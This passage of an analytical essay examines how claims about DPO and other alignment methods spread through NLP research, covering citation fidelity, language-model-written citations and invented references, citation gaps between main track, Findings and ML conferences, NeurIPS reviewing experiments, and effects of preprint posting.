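Six later papers show what else can disappear from a claim when it is cited. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reviews the method, *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) applies it to news content, and *Aligning to What?* (2025) uses it in a study of the limits of RLHF. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examines the datasets people use for DPO. *InSPO* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2025) proposes an improvement to the method, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of choosing its training pairs. The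 table covers only the passage in which each paper sums up DPO's merits.

| Paper | Description of DPO | Baseline | Model size | Tasks | Size of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | At least as effective as existing methods | PPO and others | Up to 6 billion parameters | Sentiment, summaries, dialogue | Reported in the experiments |
| *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* | Simpler to implement, with more stable training | RLHF | Missing | Missing | Missing |
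| *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* | "more stable, efficient, and practical" | RLHF | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| *Aligning to What?* | "increasingly favored" because it needs less memory | PPO | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Djuhera and colleagues | A favourite for "efficiency and simplicity" | Methods with a reward model | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Li and colleagues | Standard, with its variants, for "simplicity and offline stability" | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
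| Oh and colleagues | Effective, as is RLHF | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

How much the missing details matter depends on the claim. DPO needs less memory than PPO by design, so that claim doesn't rest on one experiment with one model. Rafailov and colleagues supported the stability claim mainly with a mathematical argument about why PPO can be unstable, and with results showing that DPO needed almost no tuning. Researchers have to test whether DPO also trains more stably on larger models or other tasks. "Standard" and "favored" are claims about how many people use DPO, which a paper introducing the method could not have established.

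An author citing the original DPO paper in 2026 has good reason to leave out that it tested models only up to 6 billion parameters, because researchers have since applied DPO to models with 70 billion. But readers who follow the citation won't find that later evidence in the 2023 paper.

Fidelity scores would probably miss much of this loss. In their discussion section, Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO performs about as well as existing RLHF methods or better, without repeating the model sizes. A later author who writes the same thing would get a high score for matching that sentence almost perfectly.

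Some authors keep or add qualifications. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says DPO is more stable than PPO but warns that it may explore less varied answers. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) says DPO generalizes less well than RLHF with PPO.

The six papers in the table are hand-picked, so they illustrate how details get lost but can't show how often. To estimate that, researchers would need a random sample of the papers that cite DPO, with at least two people checking whether each description states the baseline, model sizes, tasks and size of gain. With 200 descriptions, they could estimate the share that omit model size to within about seven percentage points.

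### Citations written by language models

Researchers increasingly use language models to draft text and recommend references, which could change how papers describe earlier work. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,746 main-track papers from the 2025 ACL, EMNLP and NAACL conferences. They removed each sentence that contained a citation and asked six language models to suggest real papers to cite and write a replacement sentence. The models received the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works to cite.

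Another language model then labelled the original and replacement sentences as supporting, contrasting or only mentioning the cited work. It labelled 19% of the human citations as contrasting, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% for the six models. Five of the six also wrote more supporting citations than people did. Of GPT-5.1's citations, 41% were labelled supporting, compared with 21% of the human ones.

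In one case, the human authors had cited a study to argue that language models fail at a practical form of reasoning about other people's minds. GPT-5.1 cited a different paper and wrote that models can show such abilities. Across the six models, 12.5% to 31.1% of the sentences that replaced contrasting citations were supporting, while 3.6% to 7.6% of those that replaced supporting citations were contrasting.

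The 19% includes citations that dispute earlier findings and citations of competing methods or outperformed baselines, because Liu and colleagues counted all of these as contrasting. The lower figures for models could mean fewer disputes, fewer comparisons with competing methods or baselines, or both.

The labels are imperfect, but labelling errors don't seem to explain the result. Three people independently labelled 90 of the human sentences, and the labelling model agreed with their majority on 73%. They also labelled the replacements GPT-5.1 had supplied for 77 of those sentences. By majority vote, 26% of the human sentences in these pairs were contrasting, compared with 18% of the replacements. The difference is only about six sentences, but both language models that Liu and colleagues used as judges also found a drop.

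The models also tended to pick much more heavily cited papers than people did, especially for supporting citations. For contrasting citations, they chose papers that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older on average. Authors who accepted these suggestions would give well-known methods more citations and might compare their own work with outdated alternatives. Access to web search barely changed GPT-5.1's tone.

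These results don't show how authors use AI. The models had to predict a missing sentence from very little context, while an author can supply the whole paper, explain the intended criticism and edit the answer. Some of the "human" sentences may also have been written with AI's help, since the papers date from 2025. The six models are also much less capable than the best ones now available.

Even if authors used such models without editing the output, the effect would depend on how often they did so. Suppose models wrote a fifth of all citation sentences, and 14% of those were contrasting, compared with 19% of the sentences people wrote. The overall share of contrasting sentences would be 18%, and a study of real papers could easily miss a drop of one percentage point.

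Liu and colleagues could not find many of the papers the models suggested. Depending on the model, between 39.5% and 81.9% of the suggested references matched a record in Dimensions, a large publication database, compared with 86.7% of the human references. In a check of 100 unmatched titles from GPT-5.1, 79 were invented or were inaccurate versions of real titles.

### References to papers that don't exist

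Some invented references reach published papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025, including workshops. They found 295 papers with at least one invented reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

| Track | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | 7 papers (0.25%) | 80 papers (1.89%) |
| Findings | 5 (0.22%) | 73 (2.24%) |
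| Student, industry and demonstration papers | 2 (0.57%) | 25 (3.55%) |
| Workshops | 6 (0.33%) | 97 (4.03%) |
| All | 20 (0.28%) | 275 (2.59%) |

The rate rose sharply in every track. In 2025, workshops had about twice the main track's rate, but the difference between the main track and Findings could be due to chance. EMNLP, the last of the three conferences that year, had the most affected papers, with 154. Its rate was 3.3% in the main track and 3.2% in Findings.

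The method was bound to miss some invented references. Software extracted about 740,000 references, and Sakai and colleagues concentrated on those that mentioned an ACL venue or arXiv, so an invented journal article would usually have escaped notice. The software then looked for similar titles in several databases, so an invented title that closely resembled a real one could also pass. These steps left 4,104 suspect references in 2,950 papers, which the researchers checked by hand, generally trusting the authors in doubtful cases. They stopped checking a paper once they found an invented reference, so 295 is the number of papers with at least one.

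The definition of "invented", however, may slightly inflate the count of invented references. It includes references that resemble a real paper but get at least two important details wrong, such as the authors and the venue, and some of these may be garbled references to real work.

Invented references barely affect the citation counts of famous methods. A reference to a nonexistent paper adds nothing to the count for DPO. At worst, it replaces a citation DPO should have received, or garbles one so badly a database can't match it. Even if all 4,104 suspect references were invented, they would make up only about 0.6% of the references the software extracted.

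The 295 papers with suspect references are more informative about peer review. All had been accepted, and about two thirds had only one or two suspect references among dozens of ordinary ones. A reviewer would have to look up every reference to be sure of finding them. Checking that a cited paper exists is much easier than checking that it supports the sentence citing it, so if reviewers don't have time for the first check, they probably don't do the second very often.

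An invented reference doesn't prove that an author used AI to write the paper, because the author may have copied it from elsewhere. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent ACL paper with its own entry in Google Scholar. They recommend giving authors software to check references before submission and argue against automatic penalties. ACL's organisers were stricter in 2026 and rejected papers with invented references.

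It's not clear whether alignment papers are more likely than others to contain invented references. At EMNLP 2025, the area for safety and alignment of language models had one of the higher rates of papers with them. But when Sakai and colleagues compared titles, words such as "preference" and "human" were more typical of papers in which they had found no invented references.

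## Main track, Findings and machine learning conferences

Citation rates differ between alignment papers in the main track of NLP conferences, in Findings and at general ML conferences. One possible reason is that more researchers see a paper with a main-track or NeurIPS label, and some of them cite it. Another is that authors and reviewers steer papers that would have spread anyway towards the more prestigious venues.

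If the spread of a technique claim depends mostly on visibility, two equally well-supported claims about DPO could spread to very different extents because one committee was more generous than another.

Simple comparisons between venues can't show whether prestigious venues bring papers more citations or accept papers that would have been highly cited anyway. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that more selective computer systems conferences had more citations per paper, with a correlation of −0.59 between acceptance rate and citations, but both explanations predict this. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) cites an older analysis by Per Seglen, who concluded that highly cited papers make a venue prestigious and not the reverse.

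### Main track and Findings

The most direct comparison of the two tiers is *Quality of ACL "Findings"*, a blog post by KInIT, a Slovak AI research institute. In late July 2024, KInIT collected Google Scholar citation counts for 34,643 papers in 49 conference proceedings from 2020 to 2023. Nine of the proceedings were Findings volumes: four from EMNLP, three from ACL, and one each from NAACL and EACL, the association's European conference.

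The comparison is between proceedings from the same year, mainly by h-index. A volume has an h-index of 50 if 50 of its papers have at least 50 citations each and it doesn't have 51 papers with at least 51. A single highly cited paper barely affects this number.

Every Findings volume had a lower h-index than the corresponding main proceedings. The gap was over 30% for every volume except EMNLP 2023, and it reached 40% for some earlier ones. The smaller gap for EMNLP 2023 may not last, because its papers had been out for less than eight months. Findings papers also tended to have fewer citations on average.

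Larger volumes tend to have higher h-indices, which explains some of the h-index gap between the main track and Findings, but probably not most of it. From 2020 to 2025, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL published about 71 Findings papers for every 100 main-track papers. If both tiers had the same long-tailed pattern of citations, a volume that much smaller would have an h-index roughly 10% to 15% lower.

The Findings volumes of ACL and EMNLP had citation records similar to those of conferences in class A, the second-highest class in the CORE ranking of computing conferences. CORE puts ACL and EMNLP themselves in the top class, A\*.

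KInIT did not adjust for topic or try to separate visibility from selection. Findings papers usually don't get a talk at the conference, and some researchers distrust the label, so fewer people may notice them. But the chairs also chose to leave these papers out of the main track. The blog post suggests checking how much authorship overlaps between the two tiers, since a large overlap would mean that mostly the same laboratories write both.

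Chen and colleagues covered far more papers in their study of computing hardware and citations. They analyzed 13,921 main-track papers and, in an appendix, 9,917 Findings papers from the same conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. The citation results use the 2,194 main-track and 1,620 Findings papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported both the type and number of GPUs.

| Measure of citation | Main track, with ten times the GPU capability | Findings, with ten times the GPU capability |
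|---|---|---|
| Percentile within NLP topic and year | 3.5 points higher | 4.6 points higher |
| Percentile supplied by OpenAlex | 1.3 points higher | 4.0 points higher |
| Citations plus one, on a logarithmic scale | 18.8% higher | 23.0% higher |
| Expected number of citations | 61.2% higher | 47.7% higher |
| Chance of being in the top 10% | 3.8 points higher | 5.9 points higher |

None of the differences between the tiers is statistically significant. The difference in OpenAlex percentile comes closest, with a p-value of 0.051, but Chen and colleagues ran five such tests, and correcting for that weakens the result further.

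This table shows that citations rise with hardware about equally steeply in both tiers. It doesn't show whether the two tiers get similar numbers of citations, because the statistical model gives each tier its own starting level for every conference and year, and these starting levels absorb any general advantage of the main track. Chen and colleagues could have used the same dataset to estimate that advantage, but their question was about hardware.

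Findings papers reported their hardware more often than main-track papers. About 58.7% named an identifiable GPU model, compared with 49.6% of main-track papers, and 42.2% also gave the number of GPUs, compared with 38.5%. Timing probably explains part of the difference. Reporting became much more common between 2020 and 2025, and Findings papers are more recent on average because ACL and NAACL added the tier later than EMNLP did. Still, these figures give no reason to think that Findings authors document their experiments less carefully, and the two tiers had similar rates of invented references in 2025. Findings papers did use fewer GPUs, with a median of two compared with four in the main track.

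### Where NLP researchers now publish

Jurgens tracked how the choice of venue changed among 4,181 established NLP authors. Each had published at least three NLP papers between 2015 and 2020, making up at least half of their output, and at least one more between 2021 and 2026. For each author, he calculated the share of papers at each type of venue in the two periods. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

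| Type of venue | All papers | Papers as first or last author |
|---|---|---|
| Main tracks of NLP conferences | −19.2 | −21.0 |
| Findings | +14.8 | +12.0 |
| WMT (machine translation) and LREC | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| NLP journals | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| General ML venues | +8.6 | +5.6 |
| AAAI and IJCAI, two broad AI conferences | −4.6 | −4.8 |

The rise of Findings offsets most of the fall in main-track papers. The Findings tier did not exist until the last year of the earlier period, so it was almost certain to grow. The combined share of the main tracks and Findings fell by only 4.4 points. Some papers now in Findings would once have been accepted to the main track, and others would have gone to another venue or stayed unpublished.

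If every author's shares total 100% in both periods, the changes in each column should add up to zero, but they add up to −4.9 in the first column and −13.4 in the second. The second total is probably negative because some authors had no first- or last-author papers in the later period. The falls in the table are therefore probably somewhat too large and the gains too small.

The yearly figures also show the move to ML conferences. These authors published about 4% of their papers at general ML venues in 2015 and 31% in 2025, while their \*ACL share fell from nearly 80% to 63%. The \*ACL share fell least among authors with the highest h-indices, by about 8 percentage points less than among those with the lowest.

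New NLP researchers also shifted toward general ML venues. Jurgens studied 3,568 people with at least three first-author NLP papers who published the first of these between 2019 and 2024. Among those who started in 2019, 84% published most of their first three at \*ACL venues, compared with 74% of those who started in 2024. The share who published mostly at general ML venues rose from 5% to 21%. In a separate group of PhD students, the trend remained after he controlled for where their advisers published.

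Authors may have switched venues, or they may have switched to topics that suit ML conferences. Jurgens separated the two with a method called Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose papers on language models grow from 20% to 40% of authors' output, and the share of those papers that go to ML conferences grows from 10% to 30%. Language model papers at ML conferences then rise from 2% to 12% of all output. Of that ten-point gain:

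- Four points come from the change of topic: 20 more points of output, at an average rate of 20% going to ML conferences.
- Six points come from the change of venue: a rate 20 points higher, applied to an average of 30% of output.

With broad subject labels from OpenAlex, 58% of the real gain at ML venues came from authors submitting work on the same topics to different venues. With 50 narrower topics, that share was about half, and essentially all of the \*ACL decline came from a change in what people work on. The narrower topics seem more trustworthy here because the broad labels are too coarse to show a move from parsing to RLHF.

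### The citation premium at ML conferences

Citations could be one reason for the move. To estimate the citation premium, Jurgens compared each ML conference paper's citations with those of the three most similar \*ACL papers from the same year, which served as an estimate of how the paper would have fared at an \*ACL venue. He found the matches with software that turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, giving papers with similar content similar lists.

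ML conferences may simply attract better-known authors, so a second version matched the ML papers of 4,015 authors who had published in both places with each author's own most similar \*ACL papers.

Both versions used the natural logarithm of citations plus one, which limits the influence of extremely popular papers. Adding one makes it possible to include papers with no citations. The coefficient is the average difference between the logarithms, after adjustments, and raising *e* to that power turns it back into a ratio:

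*e*^0.557 ≈ 1.75, or 75% more

*e*^0.777 ≈ 2.18, or 118% more

For an \*ACL paper with 20 citations, the first figure implies that a similar ML paper would have (20 + 1) × 1.75 − 1, or about 36, and the second implies about 45. Allowing for sampling error, the first premium could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 86%, and the second from 99% to 138%.

| Comparison | Coefficient | Premium |
|---|---|---|
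| Each ML paper with three similar \*ACL papers | 0.557 | 75% |
| Each ML paper with the same author's most similar \*ACL paper | 0.777 | 118% |
| No matching, with controls for field, age and author position | 0.47 | 60% |
| No matching, same authors compared across venues | 0.54 | 71% |

The last two rows, which come from an appendix, suggest that the 118% depends a good deal on the matching method. Matches within an author's own work are looser because each author has a limited number of papers. The lower within-author estimate, 71%, is close to the 75% for all papers.

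### How much of the premium is due to the venue

Jurgens argues that well-known authors can't be the cause of the premium, because it doesn't shrink when he holds the author constant. That seems right, but the same author writes stronger and weaker papers and may send the stronger ones to NeurIPS.

Matching papers by their abstracts can't detect differences in how thorough the work is. Two abstracts might both report a variant of DPO that beats the original on standard tests, even if one paper tried it on a single small model and the other on six models with several random seeds and working code. The software would score the two abstracts as nearly identical. The matching also doesn't account for how early each paper appeared as a preprint.

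The hidden difference between papers wouldn't have to be enormous to explain the premium. In Mohammad's older NLP data, a 75% premium would take the median paper from 12 citations to about 22, roughly the 65th percentile. If authors' and reviewers' choices gave ML conferences papers that would have been cited that much more anyway, the venue itself might add nothing.

Another problem is that Jurgens includes Findings, WMT and LREC in the \*ACL family and doesn't mention removing them for this comparison. By his counts, they account for 43% of the family's papers since 2021. Suppose they typically get 40% fewer citations than the rest, which is an invented figure but not an extreme one. If they made up the same share of the matches, they would lower the group's average logarithm by 0.22. Without them, the coefficient would drop from 0.557 to about 0.34, and the premium from 75% to 40%, which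 would be the more relevant figure for an author choosing between NeurIPS and the ACL main track.

The ML group may also be too broad. The main comparison has 127,456 rows, which at four papers per match means about 31,900 ML papers. Yet Jurgens classified only 9,705 papers at general ML venues as being about NLP. Counting each of those twice, once for the first author and once for the last, gives only 19,410. Many of the ML papers must therefore be on other subjects and matched with the nearest \*ACL paper, so some of the premium could be a difference between fields.

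Jurgens describes the premium in his results as "a content-conditional venue effect", but he states in his limitations section that he makes no causal claim that an ML venue will increase a paper's citations. The figures support this more cautious reading, in which ML papers get substantially more citations than \*ACL papers with similar abstracts, for reasons that may or may not have to do with the venue.

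Ma and colleagues provide a useful check because they left out Findings, workshops and short papers. Their figures cover 2014 to 2024.

| Conference | Average citations | Median citations | Papers with over 100 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 230 | 35 | 26.9% |
| ACL | 98 | 32 | 20.8% |
| NAACL | 163 | 26 | 15.8% |
| EMNLP | 81 | 20 | 13.7% |

The average ICLR paper has more than twice as many citations as the average ACL paper, but the median ICLR paper has only 9% more than the median ACL paper. Much of the difference in averages comes from the most cited papers, since 2.9% of ICLR papers have at least 1,000 citations, compared with 1.1% of ACL papers. The median ICLR paper has 75% more citations than the median EMNLP paper, so any citation advantage from publishing at ICLR depends heavily on which \*ACL conference an author would otherwise have chosen.

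This comparison understates ICLR's lead, because ICLR grew faster than ACL and its papers are therefore younger on average. When Ma and colleagues counted citations over one year only, ICLR still came first overall. ACL came second, ahead of NeurIPS, which was roughly level with NAACL. If ML conferences in general had a citation premium, NeurIPS should have ranked ahead of ACL too. But these rankings cover whole conferences, and NeurIPS publishes a lot of work unrelated to language, so its NLP papers might be cited more than its average paper.

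### When two committees review the same papers

Selection would convincingly explain most of these gaps if reviewers could reliably pick out the best papers. NeurIPS has tested how consistently they choose. In 2014, its program chairs sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin et al., 2023) reports a larger repeat by the 2021 chairs, in which reviewers did not know that a second committee had the same paper.

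| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement if committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 2014 figure is imprecise because it depends on so few accepted papers. The similar result in the other year makes it more believable and suggests that the conference's growth had not made reviewing noisier.

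One flaw in the 2021 experiment may exaggerate the disagreement. Authors had to answer both sets of reviews, and some put most of their effort into the copy with the better scores. In 50 cases they replied only to that copy's reviews. Only two of those 50 papers were accepted, so the effect on the overall figure was probably small.

Many disagreements were about borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews and got feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of responses, the chair said the paper could have gone either way. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method. These cases are more worrying than differences of taste for someone relying on a paper's claims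 about a technique.

Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to estimate where the inconsistency came from. They split each score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers of a paper saw in it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed the second part, the other two had almost equal variances (1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the variation in the adjusted scores was personal opinion.

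They also caution that consistent decisions needn't be correct. Two committees that accepted papers with the longest reference lists would agree perfectly.

### Review scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the papers had received. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' judgments of whether a paper was likely to have a major impact were slightly better predictors, at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and later attracts citations.

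Review scores predicted citations better for rejected papers than for accepted ones. The researchers found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, of which 427 had appeared at other venues, and for these the correlation between score and citations was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones.

Part of this pattern has a more mundane explanation. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation usually shrinks when one of the measures covers a narrow range. The second figure also excludes the 584 rejected papers that could not be found.

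Rejection did not stop papers from spreading. One rejected paper now has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) also reports that many submissions rejected from ICLR between 2017 and 2019 became highly cited, and that rejected papers with better scores tended to do better.

A correlation of 0.22 sounds too weak to matter, but it could produce a large gap between main-track and Findings papers without any help from visibility. Suppose that chairs fill the main track with the top 35% of papers by score and Findings with the next 33%, as in the proportions for ACL 2026. If scores follow a bell curve, the average main-track paper scores about 1.1 standard deviations above the average Findings paper. In Mohammad's data, the standard deviation of log citations is about 1.5. The expected difference in log citations is then:

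0.22 × 1.1 × 1.5 ≈ 0.36, or about 44% more citations for the main track

With the correlation for accepted papers, 0.05, the same calculation gives only 9%. The right value for \*ACL conferences is unknown but may lie between these two. Selection alone could explain much of the gap that KInIT found if the value is near the higher end, but if it is near the lower end, something else must contribute, and visibility is the obvious candidate.

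### The border between main track and Findings

No \*ACL conference seems to have published an experiment like the ones at NeurIPS, but the NeurIPS results allow a rough estimate. In 2021, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. If scores follow a bell curve, 51% of accepted papers would be expected to be accepted again with that correlation, close to the 49% that were. Applying the same correlation to ACL 2026's proportions gives the following estimates, rounded to the nearest ten.

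| First decision | Second committee chooses main track | Second committee chooses Findings | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Findings | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Rejected | 10% | 30% | 60% |

The estimate for the main track fits another result from 2021. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that if NeurIPS had accepted 34% of submissions, about the same share as ACL's main track, a second committee reviewing the same submissions would have rejected 43% of the accepted papers.

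Findings is the least stable of the three decisions because different reviewers could move a paper up or down. They would have accepted about three in ten Findings papers to the main track and rejected about as many. The real figures could be higher, since authors had already held back many of their weaker papers before committing the rest to ACL.

The selection of top papers is even less reliable. In 2021, one NeurIPS committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both.

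Publication in the main track rather than Findings is a weak reason to trust a paper's claims about a technique such as DPO. It may be better than nothing, but a reader would learn much more by checking whether the baseline was tuned properly.

Researchers can also use inconsistent decisions to measure how much visibility the main track gives a paper. If luck decides which of two similar papers gets into the main track, a later difference in their citations must come largely from the track itself. The NeurIPS experiments don't allow this comparison because the chairs published nearly every paper that either committee accepted, which left almost no rejected papers to compare with the disputed ones they published.

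The alternative is to compare papers just above and just below the acceptance line. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) uses 31,711 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 and defines a narrow band of scores around the point where a paper has a 50% chance of acceptance. Within this band, the chance still rises from about 12% at the bottom to 86% at the top. Papers at the two ends aren't interchangeable, so a study would have to compare papers with nearly the same score.

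Outsiders can do such a study for ICLR because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers. ACL Rolling Review does not, so the organisers would have to do the study for main track and Findings themselves or share the scores. They could match main track and Findings papers with the same scores, topic and year, then compare their citations after two or three years.

### What is known about alignment papers

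None of these studies reports separate results for alignment papers. KInIT didn't break down its figures by topic. Chen and colleagues sorted papers into 29 topics but used the topics mainly to make fair comparisons and to describe hardware. The 2014 and 2021 reviewing experiments predate DPO and GRPO.

Jurgens provides the closest evidence. His instructions for identifying NLP papers include RLHF and alignment when the contribution concerns language, so his data must contain many alignment papers. He also tracked where papers on each topic appeared. Among the ten largest topics with a substantial presence at \*ACL venues, only language models and the evaluation of language models had a falling \*ACL share. Machine translation, question answering and summarization held steady or became more concentrated there. Alignment work is closer to the two language model topics, so it has probably moved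 towards ML conferences faster than NLP as a whole. Jurgens does not report the citation premium by topic.

An NLP paper's topic seems to affect how far it spreads. *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (Zhang, 2025) examined ACL, EMNLP and NAACL papers from 1979 to 2024 and found that language modelling had the widest influence, both on other research and on patents, media and policy documents. Papers on ethics, bias and fairness drew considerable attention in policy documents but far fewer academic citations. A paper that uses DPO to improve a model's reasoning might follow the first pattern and one that uses it to reduce bias might follow the second, so an average across all alignment papers could hide both patterns.

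A direct test would need little new data. Researchers could take the papers Jurgens collected, pick out those with RLHF, DPO or GRPO in the title or abstract, and compare citation percentiles across main track, Findings and ML conferences. They would have to check the selection by hand, since about a fifth of the ML conference papers his software labelled as NLP were not about NLP. They would also need to classify the citations by function, to see whether any citation advantage came from more papers using and testing the work or only from more background mentions.

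## Preprints and company reports

Comparisons between venues treat a paper's citations as if they began when a conference published it. By then, many papers have been on arXiv for months. BERT raised NAACL's average citation count considerably, but *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) names it as a technology that was widely adopted before peer review. BERT would probably have received many of its citations whichever conference published it.

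Some papers spread without appearing at a conference. Mishkin, Tabb and Matas (2020) note in *ArXiving Before Submission Helps Everyone* that ICLR rejected the paper on SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition model, when the preprint already had over 100 citations. By 2020 the preprint had almost 3,000. GRPO also first appeared in a preprint, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. A comparison of ACL with NeurIPS leaves out both papers.

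### Citations to papers posted early

*Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) compared papers posted on arXiv before acceptance with papers posted afterwards. The sample was 4,392 papers from 16 computer science conferences between 2007 and 2016, including ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. Some notification dates were missing, so the cut-off was 28 days after each submission deadline.

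Feldman and colleagues found that papers posted before acceptance had about 65% more citations in the calendar year after the conference, with a plausible range of 41% to 94% after allowing for sampling error. When they counted only citations that seemed influential, such as those from papers that mentioned the work repeatedly or built on it, the gap was 75%. They stress that neither figure shows that early posting causes citations.

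At least three things could produce the gap. Early posting gives people more time to read and cite a paper. Authors may also post their best work early and hold back the rest. And famous authors, who get more citations anyway, may be more likely to post early.

Five years later, *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022. It paired 1,486 papers posted on arXiv before the review deadline with 1,486 similar papers that were not. The two studies treat the three explanations differently.

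| Explanation | Feldman and colleagues | Elazar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier access | Adjust for time on arXiv | Count citations from the day each paper first appeared online |
| Author fame | Adjust for the highest h-index among the authors | Match on authors' citations and the rank of their institutions |
| Better papers | No adjustment | Match on topic, length and similar features, but cannot measure quality |

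In the older data, papers whose best-known author had an h-index of at least 42 got nearly three times as many citations as those where it was 6 or less. The 65% gap was calculated after adjusting for h-index, so this kind of fame can't explain it. But an h-index doesn't measure an employer's reputation, and a new researcher at Google may attract readers that an equally new researcher elsewhere wouldn't.

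In Feldman and colleagues' model, spending longer on arXiv had no clear effect of its own. But papers posted before acceptance had nearly always been on arXiv longer, so the effect of time would have been hard to separate from the effect of early posting.

The ICLR comparison handles this better because every paper gets the same three years to collect citations. The papers posted early still had about 2.1 times as many citations as their matches. Elazar and colleagues suspect that the early papers were better in ways the study could not measure.

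Being first may also bring lasting credit. If two teams have the same idea and one posts a preprint first, later authors may keep citing that team even after the other's paper comes out. Elazar and colleagues doubted that this happens often enough to matter, but knew of no study that had measured it.

Posting an idea first doesn't guarantee attention either. Mishkin and colleagues describe how Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel posted SiLU, a mathematical function for neural networks, in June 2016. ICLR rejected the paper, and few people noticed the function. The following year, a team at Google Brain proposed the same function under the name Swish, and it became popular. The preprint eventually helped Hendrycks and Gimpel, because developers of the main software libraries adopted their name for the function.

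### Early posting and acceptance

Early posting might also help a paper get into a conference, because reviewers can find out who wrote it. Elazar and colleagues, who mainly studied this question, found that papers posted early were about ten percentage points more likely to be accepted, after adjusting for everything they could measure.

They used later citations to allow for differences in quality. In an invented example, ICLR accepts 45% of early papers and 35% of their matches, and 32% of the early papers become highly cited, compared with 25% of the matches. If early posting has no effect on citations, the seven-point citation gap must come from the papers themselves. Subtracting it from the ten-point acceptance gap leaves three points as the estimated effect of early posting on acceptance.

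The researchers repeated the real calculation with nine definitions of "highly cited". The effect was below four points in seven of them and not statistically significant in four. The two definitions they considered strongest gave effects of −2.6 and +2.2 points, neither of which was significant.

The method assumes that early posting doesn't itself attract citations. If it does, the method subtracts too much and underestimates the effect of early posting on acceptance. Because of this assumption, the study can't show whether early posting spreads a claim further.

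Elazar and colleagues found no sign that early posting helped prestigious authors more than others. In one analysis without the citation check, the estimated gain was 2.4 points for authors at the top ten institutions and about 12 points for everyone else, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference between the groups.

*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) studied ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and matched 14,012 of them to arXiv. ICLR accepted submissions that were on arXiv more often than those that were not. Among the papers on arXiv, those posted at submission or later had an acceptance rate about 6.4 percentage points higher than those posted earlier.

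Jung and colleagues advise authors to coordinate posting with submission, but their data don't support that advice. Many authors wait for acceptance before posting, so some of the later papers were on arXiv because ICLR had accepted them. This would also explain why the result seems to conflict with the earlier study, whose comparison group included papers that were never posted to arXiv.

### The end of ACL's anonymity period

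Until 2024, ACL restricted preprints to protect anonymous review. Authors could not post a preprint under their own names from one month before the submission deadline until they learned the decision. ACL's *Submission, Review and Citation Policy* allowed preprints posted before that period, but required authors to declare them and not publicize them further during it.

Mishkin and colleagues argued in 2020 that such rules do more harm than good, especially to early-career researchers. If a conference accepts 20% of submissions and each attempt is independent, a paper has a 51% chance of being rejected three times in a row (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Another team could publish the same idea in the meantime. Mishkin and colleagues acknowledged that knowing the authors' names might sway some reviewers, but in the studies they cited, the effect was no more than about five percentage points, far smaller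 than the disagreement between two committees at NeurIPS.

An ACL working group surveyed members about letting authors post and discuss preprints at any time, and ACL adopted the group's recommendations on 12 January 2024. Submissions remain anonymous. ACL Rolling Review tries to give priority to reviewers who don't know the authors' identities, and ACL warned authors not to publicize their work so widely that such reviewers become hard to find.

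Elazar and colleagues made their paper public in June 2023, before a conference accepted it. They say they will probably never know whether the early release influenced the decision.

ACL's old anonymity rule may account for some of the 75% citation advantage that Jurgens found for papers at ML conferences, because those papers could be posted earlier. A team that finished a variant of DPO two weeks before an ACL deadline had to wait months to post it under its own name. If the team had submitted to ICLR instead, it could have posted the paper immediately.

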